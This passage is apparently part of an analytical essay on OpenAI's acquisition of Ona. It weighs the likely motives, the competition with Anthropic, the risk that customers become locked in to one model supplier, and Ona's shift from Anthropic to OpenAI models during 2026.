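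Neither company said how much time the purchase would save, so any estimate is an inference. Cognition says it spent more than a year on VM isolation alone. Ona already had runners in customers' clouds and only had to make Codex work on them. On 4 July 2026, its built-in Codex Agent still ran only on Ona Cloud. By 23 August, Ona's *AWS Bedrock (OpenAI API)* explained how to run it on a customer's AWS runner. Adding this support took seven weeks at most, though Anthropic's withdrawal of its models had given Ona a reason to hurry.

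OpenAI could also build quickly on its own. It released the tunnel for private MCP servers in June and the Agents API in September. But both left customers to run the machines inside their own networks, work that Ona's runner takes over. Saving time seems to me the best explanation for buying rather than building, though this is an inference.

### Customers and competition

OpenAI also said the two companies had "multiple shared customers". The overlap means OpenAI gains fewer new accounts, but these customers had already paid for both products, which is good evidence that some companies wanted to use them together. A bank that has approved Ona's runner, network routes and permissions may also approve Codex running in Ona sooner than it would an unfamiliar system. This is an inference, and the change of owner could prompt the bank to review Ona again.

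Ona had its own reasons to sell. Landgraf wrote that OpenAI offered research and distribution on a scale "we could never reach alone". Landgraf also wrote that three months earlier a sale "was not on my mind", so the talks probably began after the middle of March. OpenAI may have been in talks with Ona while it prepared to launch the kit with Ona's competitors.

Journalists put more weight on competition with Anthropic. The Next Web's *OpenAI acquires Ona to run Codex agents inside the customer’s own cloud* describes the deal as part of a race with Anthropic's Claude Code to become the agent that large companies trust with live systems. It also reports that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before the announcement, and argues that success with large companies would appeal to investors. The timing is consistent with that motive, but the deal took weeks or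 months to negotiate, so it can't have been a response to that week's filing.

OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for users. In May, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), Anthropic put subscribers' use of outside agent tools behind a separate credit limit, and OpenAI tried to win over heavy users. But that contest was mostly about subscription prices, and it offers little evidence of who needed machines in customers' clouds.

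Ona's own product is better evidence on that point. On the day of the announcement, Ona offered Codex Agent only on Ona Cloud, while its main agent, which used Anthropic's models, also worked on runners in customers' AWS and Google Cloud accounts. A bank could therefore use Ona's main agent with Claude inside its own network, but its developers had to install and run the command-line version of Codex themselves to use it there.

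Google and Cognition also had cloud machines for agents, and other companies already sold what OpenAI's products lacked. By buying Ona, OpenAI was largely catching up.

### Control and revenue

Owning Ona also protects OpenAI from depending on a supplier that a rival could buy. OpenAI didn't give this as a reason, but it fits the company's other purchases. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Astral, whose open-source tools many Python programmers use, and said it would bring them into Codex (OpenAI, 2026). But OpenAI still relies on outside suppliers for the Agents API. It seems to want its own environment for Codex customers while letting developers choose theirs.

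Revenue is another possible motive, though this is also an inference. In the example of 200 tasks a day, over 250 working days the bank would spend $590,000 on the model and about $29,000 on machines, with the machine money going to AWS. Even if OpenAI made nothing from Ona's software, it could profit from the extra model use, as long as customers used OpenAI's models.

### Would customers find it harder to leave?

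That condition worries critics of a single company owning the model, the harness and the environment. Ona itself made the critics' argument well before the sale, saying that customers "should be able to swap without re-platforming" when a better or cheaper model appears.

Suppose a rival releases a model that does the bank's upgrades for half the price. If the bank's environment supports several companies' models, an administrator can try the new one by changing a setting. If it supports only OpenAI's models, the bank has to move its agents to another environment. It can take its code and devcontainer.json, but it has to rebuild its scheduled jobs, policies and stored secrets, and change every AWS trust policy that accepts Ona's identity tokens. Switching saves money only if the cheaper model saves more than this work costs.

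Ona replied in August 2026 that Codex "is open source, runs anywhere, and supports models from multiple providers". A customer can copy the harness and run it without Ona. But Han points out in *Use Codex CLI with Any Model Through OGX* that the command-line version expects requests and replies in OpenAI's format. Han's project, OGX, translates between that format and other models, including Claude and Llama. The integration was at an early test stage, and a bank that relied on it would have one more component to maintain.

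A rival's model may also work less well in Codex's harness than in one designed for that model. OpenAI says it designed the Agents SDK's harness around the way its own models perform best, and the same may be true of Codex's.

OpenAI has kept its promise of choice more fully for machines than for models. It lets developers use the Agents API with other suppliers' sandboxes (OpenAI, 2026). E2B publishes instructions for running the agent's commands in its sandboxes, where a new session takes about 40 seconds to start. A paused sandbox keeps its files, so a developer can return to unfinished work without using Ona. But the model still comes from OpenAI, so this choice doesn't help the bank switch to a cheaper rival.

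### What Ona supported before and after the sale

Ona initially favored other model providers over OpenAI. In October 2025, it had setup guides for using models from Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, but none for OpenAI. By 4 July 2026, three weeks after the announcement, Ona listed OpenAI alongside the other three.

Ona kept using Anthropic's models, at least initially, after its agreement with OpenAI. In late June, Ona still presented Ona Agent as its main agent and Codex as a separate option. After the announcement, Ona added Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 and made it the default for Ona Agent on Ona Cloud.

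In August, Anthropic decided to end Ona's access to its models, so Ona could no longer sell them. Ona said Anthropic hadn't asked it to cut off customers with their own Anthropic keys, but it feared that Anthropic might do so later. By 23 August, thirteen days after the sale closed, Ona had marked its Bedrock connection for Anthropic's models as deprecated, a warning that customers should stop relying on it.

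By 12 November, Ona required OpenAI model access for runners on AWS and Google Cloud. At the end of the month, customers could still edit existing connections to Anthropic and Vertex AI but no longer create new ones directly. Ona's overview of agents named only Codex Agent, and its menu listed only OpenAI's models. A developer could presumably still install Claude Code on the VM, as Ona had promised in August, but would have to manage it without the built-in support Codex gets.

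The critics were right about Ona's built-in agents. Anthropic started the change, but Ona went further than Anthropic had required, around the time OpenAI took over. It is unclear whether OpenAI ordered this. Ona may instead have decided that a second harness wasn't worth maintaining when its models could become unavailable.

OpenAI could have foreseen Anthropic's response. In June 2025, Anthropic cut the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan also cited a shortage of computing power.

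OpenAI has since decided to do much the same to a competitor, Cursor, by cutting off its access to OpenAI's models. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor* (2026) reported the decision on 30 August, less than three weeks after OpenAI completed its purchase of Ona. According to Forkast, OpenAI used a contract clause that applied when Cursor's maker changed owners, and set 12 November as the cut-off date. OpenAI cited past contract violations by Elon Musk's companies. A bank that wants to keep its choice of models therefore has to consider who might buy its environment supplier, as well as which models the supplier offers today.
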